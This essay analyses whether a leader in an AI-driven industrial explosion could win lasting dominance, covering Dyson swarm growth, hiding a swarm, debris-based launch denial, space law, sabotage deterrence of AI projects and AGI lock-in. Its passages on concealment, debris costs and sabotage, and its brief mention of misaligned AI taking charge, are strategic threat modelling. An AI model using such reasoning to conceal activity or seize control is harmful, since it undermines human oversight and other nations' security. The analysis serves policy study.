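| 5 years | 53% | 13 years |
| 1 year | 67% | 2 years 7 months |
| 8 months | 74% | 1 year 9 months |
| 1 month | over 99.9% | 11 weeks |

If the rivals start together with 60 and 40 per cent of the machines, they finish with 60 and 40 per cent of the material, however fast they double. So rapid growth makes the contest winner-takes-all only if one rival also has a head start that is long compared with the doubling time.

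Starting first could matter more than being larger. The smaller rival could finish level with the larger one by starting 18 days earlier if machines doubled every month, or seven months earlier if they doubled every year.

In an earlier example, each economy had its own limit on size, so the follower caught up after the leader stopped growing. Here both economies draw on the same limited supply of material, so whatever the leader takes leaves less for the follower, and both stop growing when the supply runs out.

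A doubling time of a month is more likely late in an industrial explosion than at the beginning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a capable robot could earn back its cost in under six months, and considers it possible that the robot population would double in months. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, though duckweed grows in water that already contains its nutrients and doesn't have to smelt iron or make computer chips. Binder estimated that a robot economy on Earth would double in about a year using the production methods of 2017, so monthly doubling would take much better technology than that.

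A reader of Stone's argument accepted that a one-year delay would be decisive but concluded that no such delay would occur, because anyone who could build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth. All the countries with this technology would therefore already be expanding as fast as they could.

This is a good argument about countries with equal technology, but a follower with worse technology might be unable to start sooner. If its AI were six months behind and this delayed its space industry by six months, the leader would end up with 63 per cent of the material at a doubling time of eight months, or 98 per cent at one month. Stone adds that a country behind on Earth might invest in space before its richer rivals did. Forethought has discussed on its podcast whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

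Davidson asked Stone whether anything about space favoured the first mover, or whether the advantage came only from superexponential growth. He also guessed that Earth had so much room for growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. There is some room, but perhaps less than he thinks. A hundredfold increase in energy from nuclear plants or fuels, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would release about as much waste heat as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. Solar panels would allow more growth because they mostly use energy that would have heated the ground anyway, and better technology could get more output from each unit of energy. Even so, an economy that doubled every year would have strong reasons to expand into space within a decade or so.

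### Hiding the work

Stone suggests that space would give a company several ways to hide the start of a swarm. It could claim to be mining asteroids, leave the collectors beside one and say that they powered the mine. It could also work on the far side of the Sun. The collectors might be only millimetres thick, so telescopes on Earth would struggle to see them edge-on. He gives concealment only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long.

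Even that may be generous, because collectors have to get rid of the heat they absorb and would glow in infrared whichever way they faced. Astronomers search for swarms around other stars by looking for this glow. A swarm at Mercury's distance that caught as much sunlight as Earth does would cover about 19 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia. A rival could also put a telescope in an orbit with a view of the far side of the Sun.

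Another reader objected that the necessary technology barely exists. People who study space mining and people who design power-beaming equipment work separately and have little funding. Bringing their work together quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and that effort would be very hard to keep secret.

Still, a builder might not need to hide anything at first. The swarm would double 24 times, out of 55 doublings in all, before it caught as much sunlight as Earth does, and until then it might look like an ordinary mining business. Even rivals who knew about every collector could misjudge how soon the swarm would become enormous.

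### The cost of catching up

Stone estimates that a swarm would grow about 80-fold in its first four years, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. That is close to the rate that Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival that started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

A large company could afford $40 billion, which is about what Amazon invests in two months. Launching the equipment would be harder. At roughly today's price of $1,000 a kilogram, $40 billion spent entirely on launches would carry 40,000 tonnes to low Earth orbit, 20 times the payload launched in 2024. A government that noticed early could probably launch that much in a few years, but the swarm would keep growing meanwhile.

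A late starter could also catch up by building better collectors. If it doubled its capacity every six months and the leader took eight, it would close an 80-fold gap in a little under 13 years. That would be soon enough if construction took 30 years, but not if it took 10. However, the first mover would have had more chances to improve its designs. Forethought lists this among the advantages of going first, along with experience in space robotics and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

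In Stone's main example, one or two asteroid-mining companies gain a lead of about five years because they already have equipment in space and claims to many asteroids. If their swarms doubled every eight months, that lead would give them more than 99 per cent of the final total. The example depends on nobody else having comparable machines for five years, and on governments letting the companies continue.

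He also says that just 0.1 per cent of a full swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. That figure is wrong on either obvious reading. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 19 billion times the energy people use. Collectors with one-third efficiency would deliver about 6 billion times what people use. The error doesn't undermine his argument, since any of these numbers would make the rest of the world's energy supply negligible. He is also right that a swarm of that size would be more than 80 per cent of the way to completion, measured in doublings, because only ten of the 55 would remain.

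### Building closer to the Sun

A swarm's owner could lose sunlight to anyone who built closer to the Sun. Stone expects this to start a race inward, which would end where the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) identifies the same limit for computers orbiting a star or black hole, since they can lose heat only by radiating it. Stone thinks the race makes several owners less likely to share the Sun, because the one with the best design might take all the light.

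But the race wouldn't necessarily favour whoever started first. A flat black sheet of iron would melt about 5 million kilometres from the Sun. A sphere just outside that distance has less than a hundredth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, so a latecomer with good heat-resistant collectors could shade a much larger swarm farther out using far less material. The leader could prevent this by moving inwards itself, and it would have more energy and factories to do it. It would be safe from shading only once it held the innermost orbits where collectors could work.

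Shading one particular rival would also be difficult. Objects closer to the Sun complete their orbits faster, so an inner collector would pass in front of everyone's outer collectors in turn, including its owner's. To keep a rival shaded, the owner would have to either surround most of the Sun or use constant thrust or the pressure of sunlight to hold its collectors between the rival and the Sun.

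Collisions are another obstacle to sharing. *Dust to Dust* (2026) finds that if a full swarm's collectors drifted unsteered on random orbits, they would collide and destroy the swarm almost at once. To prevent this, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes so that they don't cross. *Ground to Dust* (2025) considers robots that steer the collectors and turn the fragments of broken ones into replacements.

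Several owners could do this only if they agreed on who would use which orbits. A leader that had already filled the good ones could tell everyone else that there was no safe room left. But the leader's swarm would probably be easy to damage while it was small. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that a hostile AI in space could build a laser beam wider than Earth. A reader replied that an AI on Earth could wreck such a thin, wide structure with a projectile costing far less. That reply is less convincing once the swarm has vastly more energy than Earth and can defend itself.

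### Could the leader stop others from launching?

A leader could secure its head start by keeping everyone else out of space. Fin Moorhouse examined one way to do this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). The leader would first send machines into space that could survive and multiply without help from Earth. It would then fill the orbits around Earth with debris, so that nobody could follow until its machines had taken control of space.

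Moorhouse estimated the danger to a rocket from a simple formula:

expected collisions = density of debris × area of rocket × relative speed × time in the debris zone

A rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes in the crowded zone, and he expects today's debris to destroy about one such rocket in two million. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, he estimates that a runaway chain of collisions between satellites, known as *Kessler syndrome*, would destroy about 22 per cent of rockets, so getting the same number through would take roughly 28 per cent more launches. Satellites would fare much worse because they stay in the crowded zone for years.

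Someone who released debris deliberately could do more harm. The most destructive size is about a millimetre, since smaller grains do little damage and the same weight of larger pieces contains fewer of them. If each rocket met ten such grains on average and any one of them could destroy it, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one through. With a hundred grains, no feasible number of launches would be enough.

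Moorhouse estimates that it would take about 60,000 tons of debris to cause a hundred collisions per rocket, and 6,000 tons to cause ten. Both figures are ten times too low because of a unit conversion error. His formula gives 580 million kilograms for a hundred collisions, which is 580,000 tonnes. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching that much would cost $580 billion, not $60 billion. Even ten collisions per rocket would require nearly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship at 150 tonnes each, rather than the 40 he gives. The correction strengthens his conclusion that debris probably wouldn't block access to space.

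His main reason is shielding. A thin outer sheet breaks up a fast-moving grain, and a thicker wall behind it absorbs the fragments. He calculates that an aluminium wall about 0.7 centimetres thick would stop even a piece one centimetre across. That would add around ten tonnes to a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, or less if its fuel tanks, which are already about half a centimetre thick, served as part of the wall. If the grains didn't break up on the outer sheet, the rocket would need about 75 tonnes of aluminium, more than twice its empty weight. Larger rockets would need less shielding for their size because they have less surface for their volume.

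The attacker would also have trouble keeping the plan secret, because other countries would notice hundreds of rockets carrying sand or metal pellets. They could attack the launch sites or quickly send up machines of their own. An attacker with a base on the Moon would be harder to stop. But debris thrown from the Moon would swing past Earth and out again unless something slowed it down, and slowing it with the upper atmosphere would take three to six months. Even then, most of the loose grains would miss the right orbit.

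In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse says that other ways of stopping launches could prove far more effective than debris, such as sabotaging launch sites, shooting rockets down as they climb, or attacking them with weapons in orbit. He didn't study these methods, but he is hopeful that countries could defend against them. He adds that armed forces have very likely considered how to destroy nuclear missiles during their ascent. A leader that could do that reliably could stop civilian rockets the same way, without ruining the orbits its own satellites use.

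He also points out that a leader might not need to block anyone. If it grew much faster than the rest of the world, it could take most of the energy and material in space while every other country remained free to launch.

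## Would space law or rival powers stop the leader?

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The treaty is the most important of the five on space that the United Nations (2002) publishes, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Article I lets every state explore and use space, provided this benefits all countries, and gives everyone free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

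Governments are also responsible for what their companies do in space. Under Article VI, a private firm needs its government's authorisation and continuing supervision, so it couldn't lawfully build a swarm of solar collectors without a state's backing.

### Who owns what a miner digs up?

People disagree about whether Article II binds only governments or private owners as well, and whether it covers only territory or also minerals removed from it. *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, argues that until recently the usual reading ruled out all ownership, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it.

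In 2015 the US Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which gives American citizens rights to the resources they extract while disclaiming American sovereignty over any celestial body. Fishing on the high seas works similarly, since nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The libertarian columnist Tuccille, in *In Space, Regulators Seek To Boldly Go Where No Bureaucrat Has Gone*, calls the law a deliberate way around the Outer Space Treaty's requirement that exploration benefit all countries. He approves because he thinks firms need property rights before they will take risks. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

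The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies in space, in October 2020. The accords state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones around mines and bases, where other countries should avoid interfering. These zones are supposed to be temporary, but a zone around a mine that ran for fifty years would differ little from property. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) counts 67 signatories by mid-2026. China has its own framework, built around a planned lunar research station.

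The Moon Agreement of 1979 is much stricter. It makes the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning them while they are still in the ground. Its members must set up an international regime to share the benefits fairly when mining is about to become feasible. But according to Common Wealth, only 17 countries belonged in 2025, after Saudi Arabia left. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the agreement doesn't bind any of the likely leaders.

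The American reading makes sense for a mine, but it would also let a company take Mercury apart and ship it away a tonne at a time without ever claiming territory. Nobody else could use Mercury afterwards, so a judge might well call that appropriation by use. However, as Marcuzzi and Terzi point out, the treaty has no enforcement mechanism, and no international body has jurisdiction over commercial disputes in space.

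### What the law means for solar collectors

A solar collector orbiting the Sun doesn't occupy any ground, and space law protects its owner better than it protects anyone else's access to sunlight. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps control of the objects it has launched and registered, and their ownership doesn't change when they go into space. This also covers objects built on a celestial body, though the wording fits less well if a factory in open space makes collectors from Mercury's rock.

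Article II applies to space as well as to planets, so a swarm that filled all the best orbits might count as appropriation by occupation, but nobody has defined how many collectors would be too many. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, and other governments rejected the claim. Their rejection helped establish that a country can't own an orbit, but it didn't stop anyone from filling one.

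The remaining duties are mild. Article IX requires a country to consult others before doing anything it expects to interfere harmfully with their activities, so a leader would have to consult a rival before shading its collectors but wouldn't need its consent. Article XII opens bases on celestial bodies to visits from other countries, so a rival could ask to visit the launchers on Mercury but not the swarm. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and all weapons on celestial bodies, but not conventional weapons in orbit. Any member can also withdraw from the treaty with one year's notice, during which a swarm that doubled every eight months would almost triple.

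### First come, first served

Companies and countries already gain lasting advantages in space by arriving early. Satellites in geostationary orbit stay above one point on the equator, and only a limited number can fit there. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, grants the rights to use radio frequencies there to whoever applies first. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes how this led to "paper satellites", which governments and companies register without intending to launch them. The holder can keep competitors out, or sell or lease the position to someone who has a real satellite.

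By July 2026, SpaceX's Starlink network had more than 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites in low orbit, according to Phenomenal World. Marcuzzi and Terzi estimate that SpaceX launched close to 80 per cent of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025. They compare it with the East India companies, which governments were reluctant to restrain because they needed the companies against foreign competitors. Reform usually came only after a crisis. A government that depends on a company may not supervise it strictly, which weakens Article VI as a protection.

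The best sites on the Moon are near the south pole, where a few ridges get sunlight for most of the year and are close to dark craters that probably contain ice. The Belfer Center's *New space race* calls the region a focal point of competition between the United States and China. Companies also have plans for the Moon. Bilal (2025) reports that Bluefors agreed to buy up to 1,000 litres of lunar helium-3 a year from the start-up Interlune, in a deal expected to be worth $300 million.

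The owner of a nuclear reactor on the Moon could justify a large exclusion zone, because others would have to keep away from the radiation. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to have a 100-kilowatt lunar reactor ready by about 2030. He warned that the first country to put one on the Moon could declare a keep-out zone that would hamper American plans. China and Russia hope to build one in the mid-2030s.

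Plans for computing in orbit have moved fastest. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. SpaceX (2026) told the regulator in March that its Starship rocket could eventually carry millions of tons a year into orbit, far more than the 2,000 tonnes that all rockets carried in 2024.

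The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for one million orbital data centers on 25 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX had asked to have no deadlines. Under the ones the FCC set, it can still keep its permission for seven years without launching anything.

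Eight other companies, four of them American, have similar plans. Many of the satellites would use orbits that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets, so crowding is a concern. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

The plan is tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. If each satellite generated 100 kilowatts, a million of them would produce about half a per cent of the energy the world uses now. But a larger project could follow much the same procedure. A company asked its own government for permission, the government regarded the plan as a way to extend the American lead in AI, and other countries had no vote.

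### Coalitions, embargoes and attacks

If the law doesn't stop the leader, rivals might try to by jointly refusing to trade with it, but each would have a reason to break the boycott. If twenty equal countries took part, one that resumed trade would get all the benefit of its access to the leader's machines and suffer only part of the harm from making the leader stronger. The leader could also buy off members one at a time. European states needed seven coalitions and more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France, which repeatedly made separate peace deals with individual opponents.

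An embargo could act faster. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years because the supply chains are fragile. Most of the important chip suppliers are in countries allied with the United States, so an embargo would be easier to impose on China than on the United States. China's best equivalent is its control of rare-earth refining. When it restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks. But an embargo works only until the leader learns to make the missing goods, and in RAND's simulations even strong measures rarely stopped a self-reinforcing lead.

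Rivals could also attack the leader. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, just as it had declined to use its own nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons today, so a preventive attack on either would be far more dangerous than these past attacks.

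### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI), argued that if one state seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, rivals would sabotage its project. They called this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They wanted states to organise it so that the threat of sabotage would usually be enough to deter such projects.

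Under MAIM, a state would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw something dangerous, it might secretly corrupt a training run, then use larger cyberattacks, and as a last resort destroy data centres. Governments would explain in advance what would provoke them. The clearest trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM works by disabling the threat before it is complete, so it doesn't require the attacker to survive a first strike or the victim to know who attacked.

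Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, wrote the best-known critique, for RAND. They objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well keep going. Suppose that winning the race is worth V to a government, that sabotage would cost it c more than giving up, and that its chance of avoiding sabotage is p. Racing is the better choice when

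pV > (1 − p)c

If c is zero, any chance of success is enough. If winning is worth a hundred times as much as c, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would face increasingly severe attacks. That would raise c and lower p. They add that sabotage would still slow a state it didn't deter. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but a government that expected success to bring world dominance might accept very poor odds.

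The threat also has to be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the RAND critics argues that it isn't, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security against a determined state.

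Rivals would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A state with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side being sufficiently able to observe and sabotage the other's projects, but notes that the two sides could deliberately increase both abilities.

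In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise that one state would get far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could happen within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years.

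*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues more formally that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no state can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so a stable arrangement should be one. Hendrycks and Khoja say much of the danger their critics describe comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right, but that doesn't show that organised threats would reduce the danger.

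Even supporters of this kind of deterrence expect it to last only some years, until states can move to something more stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better chips and algorithms would weaken it. A project that needed a tenth as many chips could use a smaller building, which would be harder to find and easier to protect.

Some of the RAND critics prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to get through AI-fuelled conflict without losing its ability to develop AI. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to race or strike first. But resilience would help less against a leader that grew peacefully, since a follower could withstand every cyberattack and still end up with 2 per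 cent of world output.

MAIM is also designed for the software route to dominance. Autonomous research in a data centre would give rivals a particular act to object to and a particular building to attack. If a country's annual economic growth instead rose from 8 per cent to 12 per cent over a few years, rivals would have no single act or building to target. They would have to attack mines, power stations and factories across the country on the grounds that its economy was growing too fast.

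### Would nuclear weapons still protect the follower?

A country's nuclear weapons can deter an invasion only if some would survive an attack and reach their targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think sole control of superintelligence might end that deterrence, for instance through better missile defences, new drones or devastating cyberweapons. AI might also find submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors.

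The leader would need to be almost certain of stopping each warhead. If it could stop each one with probability q, and the chances were independent, it would stop all N of them with probability qᴺ. Against 100 warheads, a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would give only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of stopping them all would rise to 90 per cent. A follower with 1,000 warheads would reduce that to 37 per cent, and the United States and Russia each have several thousand.

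The missiles' chances of getting through might not be independent, however. A cyberattack on the command system could disable every missile at once, or one flaw in the leader's defences could let them all through. The leader couldn't test its defences against a real attack before risking its cities on them. That makes a disarming strike unattractive while the two sides' technology is fairly close. The argument is much weaker if the leader's technology is decades ahead and its factories can build millions of interceptors.

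Nuclear weapons may also fail to protect the follower's access to space. They are good at deterring conquest because a government facing conquest has little left to lose. A threat to start a nuclear war over solar collectors near Mercury would be much harder to believe. The leader could take most of the solar system in small steps, none of which would be worth a war.

### Why a promise might not be enough

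The leader could try to avoid a conflict by promising its rivals a share, or at least their independence, as Davidson suggested. But it would have to keep that promise after becoming strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and James Fearon showed in 1995 how it can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose the resources in dispute are worth 100. A war now would destroy 20 and leave the leader with 50 and the follower with 30. Both would do better by agreeing to split the resources 60–40. But if the follower waits until the leader is far stronger, a war would leave the follower with only 2. The leader could then cut the follower's share from 40 to 3, and the follower would still be better off accepting. If the follower expects this, it will fight now to get 30 rather than 3.

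The follower might wait if its power declined slowly, because it could enjoy its 40 per cent for decades before the leader took it away. Rapid growth removes most of that time and makes the leader's future advantage larger. Both changes increase the temptation to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about trust when they say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

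The leader could make its offer more credible by handing over something it couldn't easily take back. If the follower received 40 per cent of the first self-copying machines in space, it would keep that share as long as both fleets grew at the same rate, without relying on future payments. The follower would still need to defend its machines, and the leader would have to give away technology that might let the follower overtake it.

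A promise of independence on Earth is easier to believe than a promise of an equal share. A leader with most of the Sun's energy would gain little from conquering Germany or Brazil, so it would lose almost nothing by keeping its word. But those countries would depend on every later government of the leading country reaching the same conclusion.

### Would rivals respond in time?

Rivals would probably notice an industrial explosion. In the example of two closed economies that start at 60 and 40, after 20 years the leader is growing by 7.5 per cent a year and the follower by 3.3 per cent, a difference anyone could see in ordinary statistics. At that point the follower still produces almost half as much as the leader, enough to make an embargo or a military threat serious, but ten years later it produces only a sixth as much.

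The follower would therefore have to act while its own economy was doing better than ever. Its voters might not accept an embargo, let alone a war, just because another country was growing twice as fast. By the time the danger was obvious to everyone, the follower might have lost most of its ability to resist.

An intelligence explosion would be harder to see. Analysts can roughly estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite images, as they did in Inner Mongolia, but the images can't show what its chips are computing. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, even with the company's cooperation, and a hostile government would have to find this out by spying.

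How long a response takes matters as much as when it begins. A coalition that needs six months to agree on an embargo could still act in time if the leader's output doubles every year, but probably not if it doubles every month. The FCC took ten months to decide on even a single company's satellites, and a swarm that doubled every eight months would more than double in that time.

A cyberattack could come within days if the attacker had prepared it, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to make such preparations anyway. The fastest responses are also among the most likely to start a war by mistake. Slower responses, such as coalitions and treaties, have a good chance of working only if physical growth starts at about one doubling a year and rivals take it seriously from the beginning.

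### Agreeing on shares beforehand

Countries could try to divide space before anyone knows who will lead. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Space governance* suggests working out how to allocate property in advance. It argues that countries might agree more readily about the distant future than about next year's mining, because governments care less about gains that are far away. They might even use such agreements to show goodwill while giving up little they care about. The guide admits it isn't obvious that this happens in practice.

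The argument depends on how soon governments expect the gains. A government that discounts future gains by 5 per cent a year would value a share of the Sun's energy in a hundred years at less than 1 per cent of its eventual worth, so it might give much of it away. If it expected to receive the energy in thirty years, it would value the share at 23 per cent and bargain much harder. An agreement would therefore be easiest to reach while most governments still regard Dyson swarms as science fiction, though they also have the least interest in negotiating about them then.

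The law of the seabed offers one way to share resources in space. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a company from a rich country had to propose an area big enough for two mines if it wanted to mine the deep ocean. The International Seabed Authority then reserved half of the area for itself or for developing countries. The company couldn't know which half it would get, so it had a reason to make them equally good. A similar rule could reserve half the good orbits around the Sun, but an empty orbit is worth little to a country that can't build solar collectors. Reserving a share of the collectors or their energy would help poorer countries more.

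The seabed also shows how such rules can fail. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. A UN working group is discussing the legal aspects of using space resources, but 80,000 Hours describes it as slow. Common Wealth adds that groups with links to the space industry can submit proposals to it.

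The leader could make every other country vastly richer than any country is today by sharing just 1 per cent of the Sun's output. But a country with 1 per cent could not defend it against a leader with 99. To stop the leader from taking their share later, the other countries would need enough of the output to fight back, and the leader would be much less willing to give them that much.

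## What would make the advantage last?

Suppose one country, bloc or company has outgrown everyone else and holds most of the world's resources. Past dominant powers lost their position because rulers died, their own people turned against them, foreigners defeated them, or new technologies and ideas changed what people wanted. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could remove all these causes and let a dominant institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

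They argue only that this would be feasible. They assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument has no bearing on whether a small lead can grow into such dominance.

### What has ended dominance before

A ruler who existed as software wouldn't age. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

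It isn't clear how much difference it would make if leaders didn't age. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, but one who dies in office may leave the regime to someone with different ideas.

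Revolts usually succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. An institution whose AI systems did the fighting, policing and factory work wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation. It could also use AI to watch everybody. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, assigning one AI to each of eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the bill would be between 2 per cent and slightly more than 100 per cent of today's output. An industrial explosion would make it easier to afford. MacAskill adds that a regime wouldn't need to watch its citizens if it designed them to approve of it.

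Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world hegemon would have no foreign rivals unless it encountered an alien civilization. New technology would stop causing upheavals once people had discovered nearly everything. An institution that couldn't wait that long could ban research, but it would give up the benefits of new discoveries.

### Would the institution keep its goals?

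MacAskill describes how a hegemon could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every military and police robot to obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. This would be like Americans being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant by the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

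Copies protect very well against damage. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving a corrupted answer, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five about once in 100,000.

Even if an AI's stored data stay intact, its goals could change as it learns, and that is harder to prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and briefing several copies differently before they vote on a difficult case. These methods work best against random errors. If the original misunderstood the constitution, every copy would share the mistake, and restarting the original would restore the mistake too. The institution might then be extremely stable while doing something its founders never wanted.

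The founders would also have to solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need only human-level AI and no competitor could force it to hurry. If the institution failed to solve it, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics. They are less sure about hacking, because one flaw in a highly centralised system could affect the whole world.

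Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but no society has tried the methods it describes.

The most common objection is that history has always kept changing, so the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, yet it always settles. But the ball settles because nothing keeps pushing it, and a society would settle only if discoveries, rivals and rebellions stopped disturbing it. His reply therefore depends on the same technologies as the rest of his argument.

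### How low the risk would have to be

An institution with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of losing power each year would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. That is about one in a million per year, so natural disasters alone would put the risk slightly above that limit. However, AI systems with nuclear power or stored energy could survive a volcanic winter that starved people.

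A government wouldn't need such a low risk at first. If it were secure for ten years, it could use them to make itself secure for the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". With a 5 per cent chance of failing in each stage, it would eventually lose power, but it would have about an even chance of surviving 14 stages, or more than 160,000 years. If the chance of failure started at 5 per cent and halved with each stage, it would have a 90 per cent chance of never losing power.

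### Fifty-one against forty-nine

If the winner is a bloc or a country rather than a single actor, it could split. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the winning group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 evenly matched people, and the other 49 of the original 51 would become as irrelevant as the people they had shut out.

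People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first breakaway. Davidson gives four reasons why it might happen anyway.

One is that people take risks. Plotters stage coups even though each coup makes the next one more likely. If everyone in the group of 51 had the same chance of surviving each split, each would have a 4 per cent chance of ending up with half of everything and would otherwise end up with almost nothing. On average, each would get about 2 per cent, double their starting share. A machine without human caution might accept that gamble, but most people would rather keep a safe 1 per cent of a fast-growing economy.

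A shared ideology could also hold the winners together, and Davidson finds this more convincing. A bloc of democracies might have no obvious way to split. But by his figures, the United States produces about half the output of the American-led bloc, so it could form a majority within the bloc by adding only Canada. The other members would have to trust it not to. Shared beliefs don't guarantee that trust. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, though both countries were communist.

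Third, Davidson suggests that the members could use AI to commit never to split. They might jointly build AI systems that embody their agreement and arm those systems to enforce it. Each member would have to verify that all the others' military and police AIs followed the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. If this became possible, all 100 people could bind themselves the same way before anyone broke away, so the method might prevent the first split as easily as the second.

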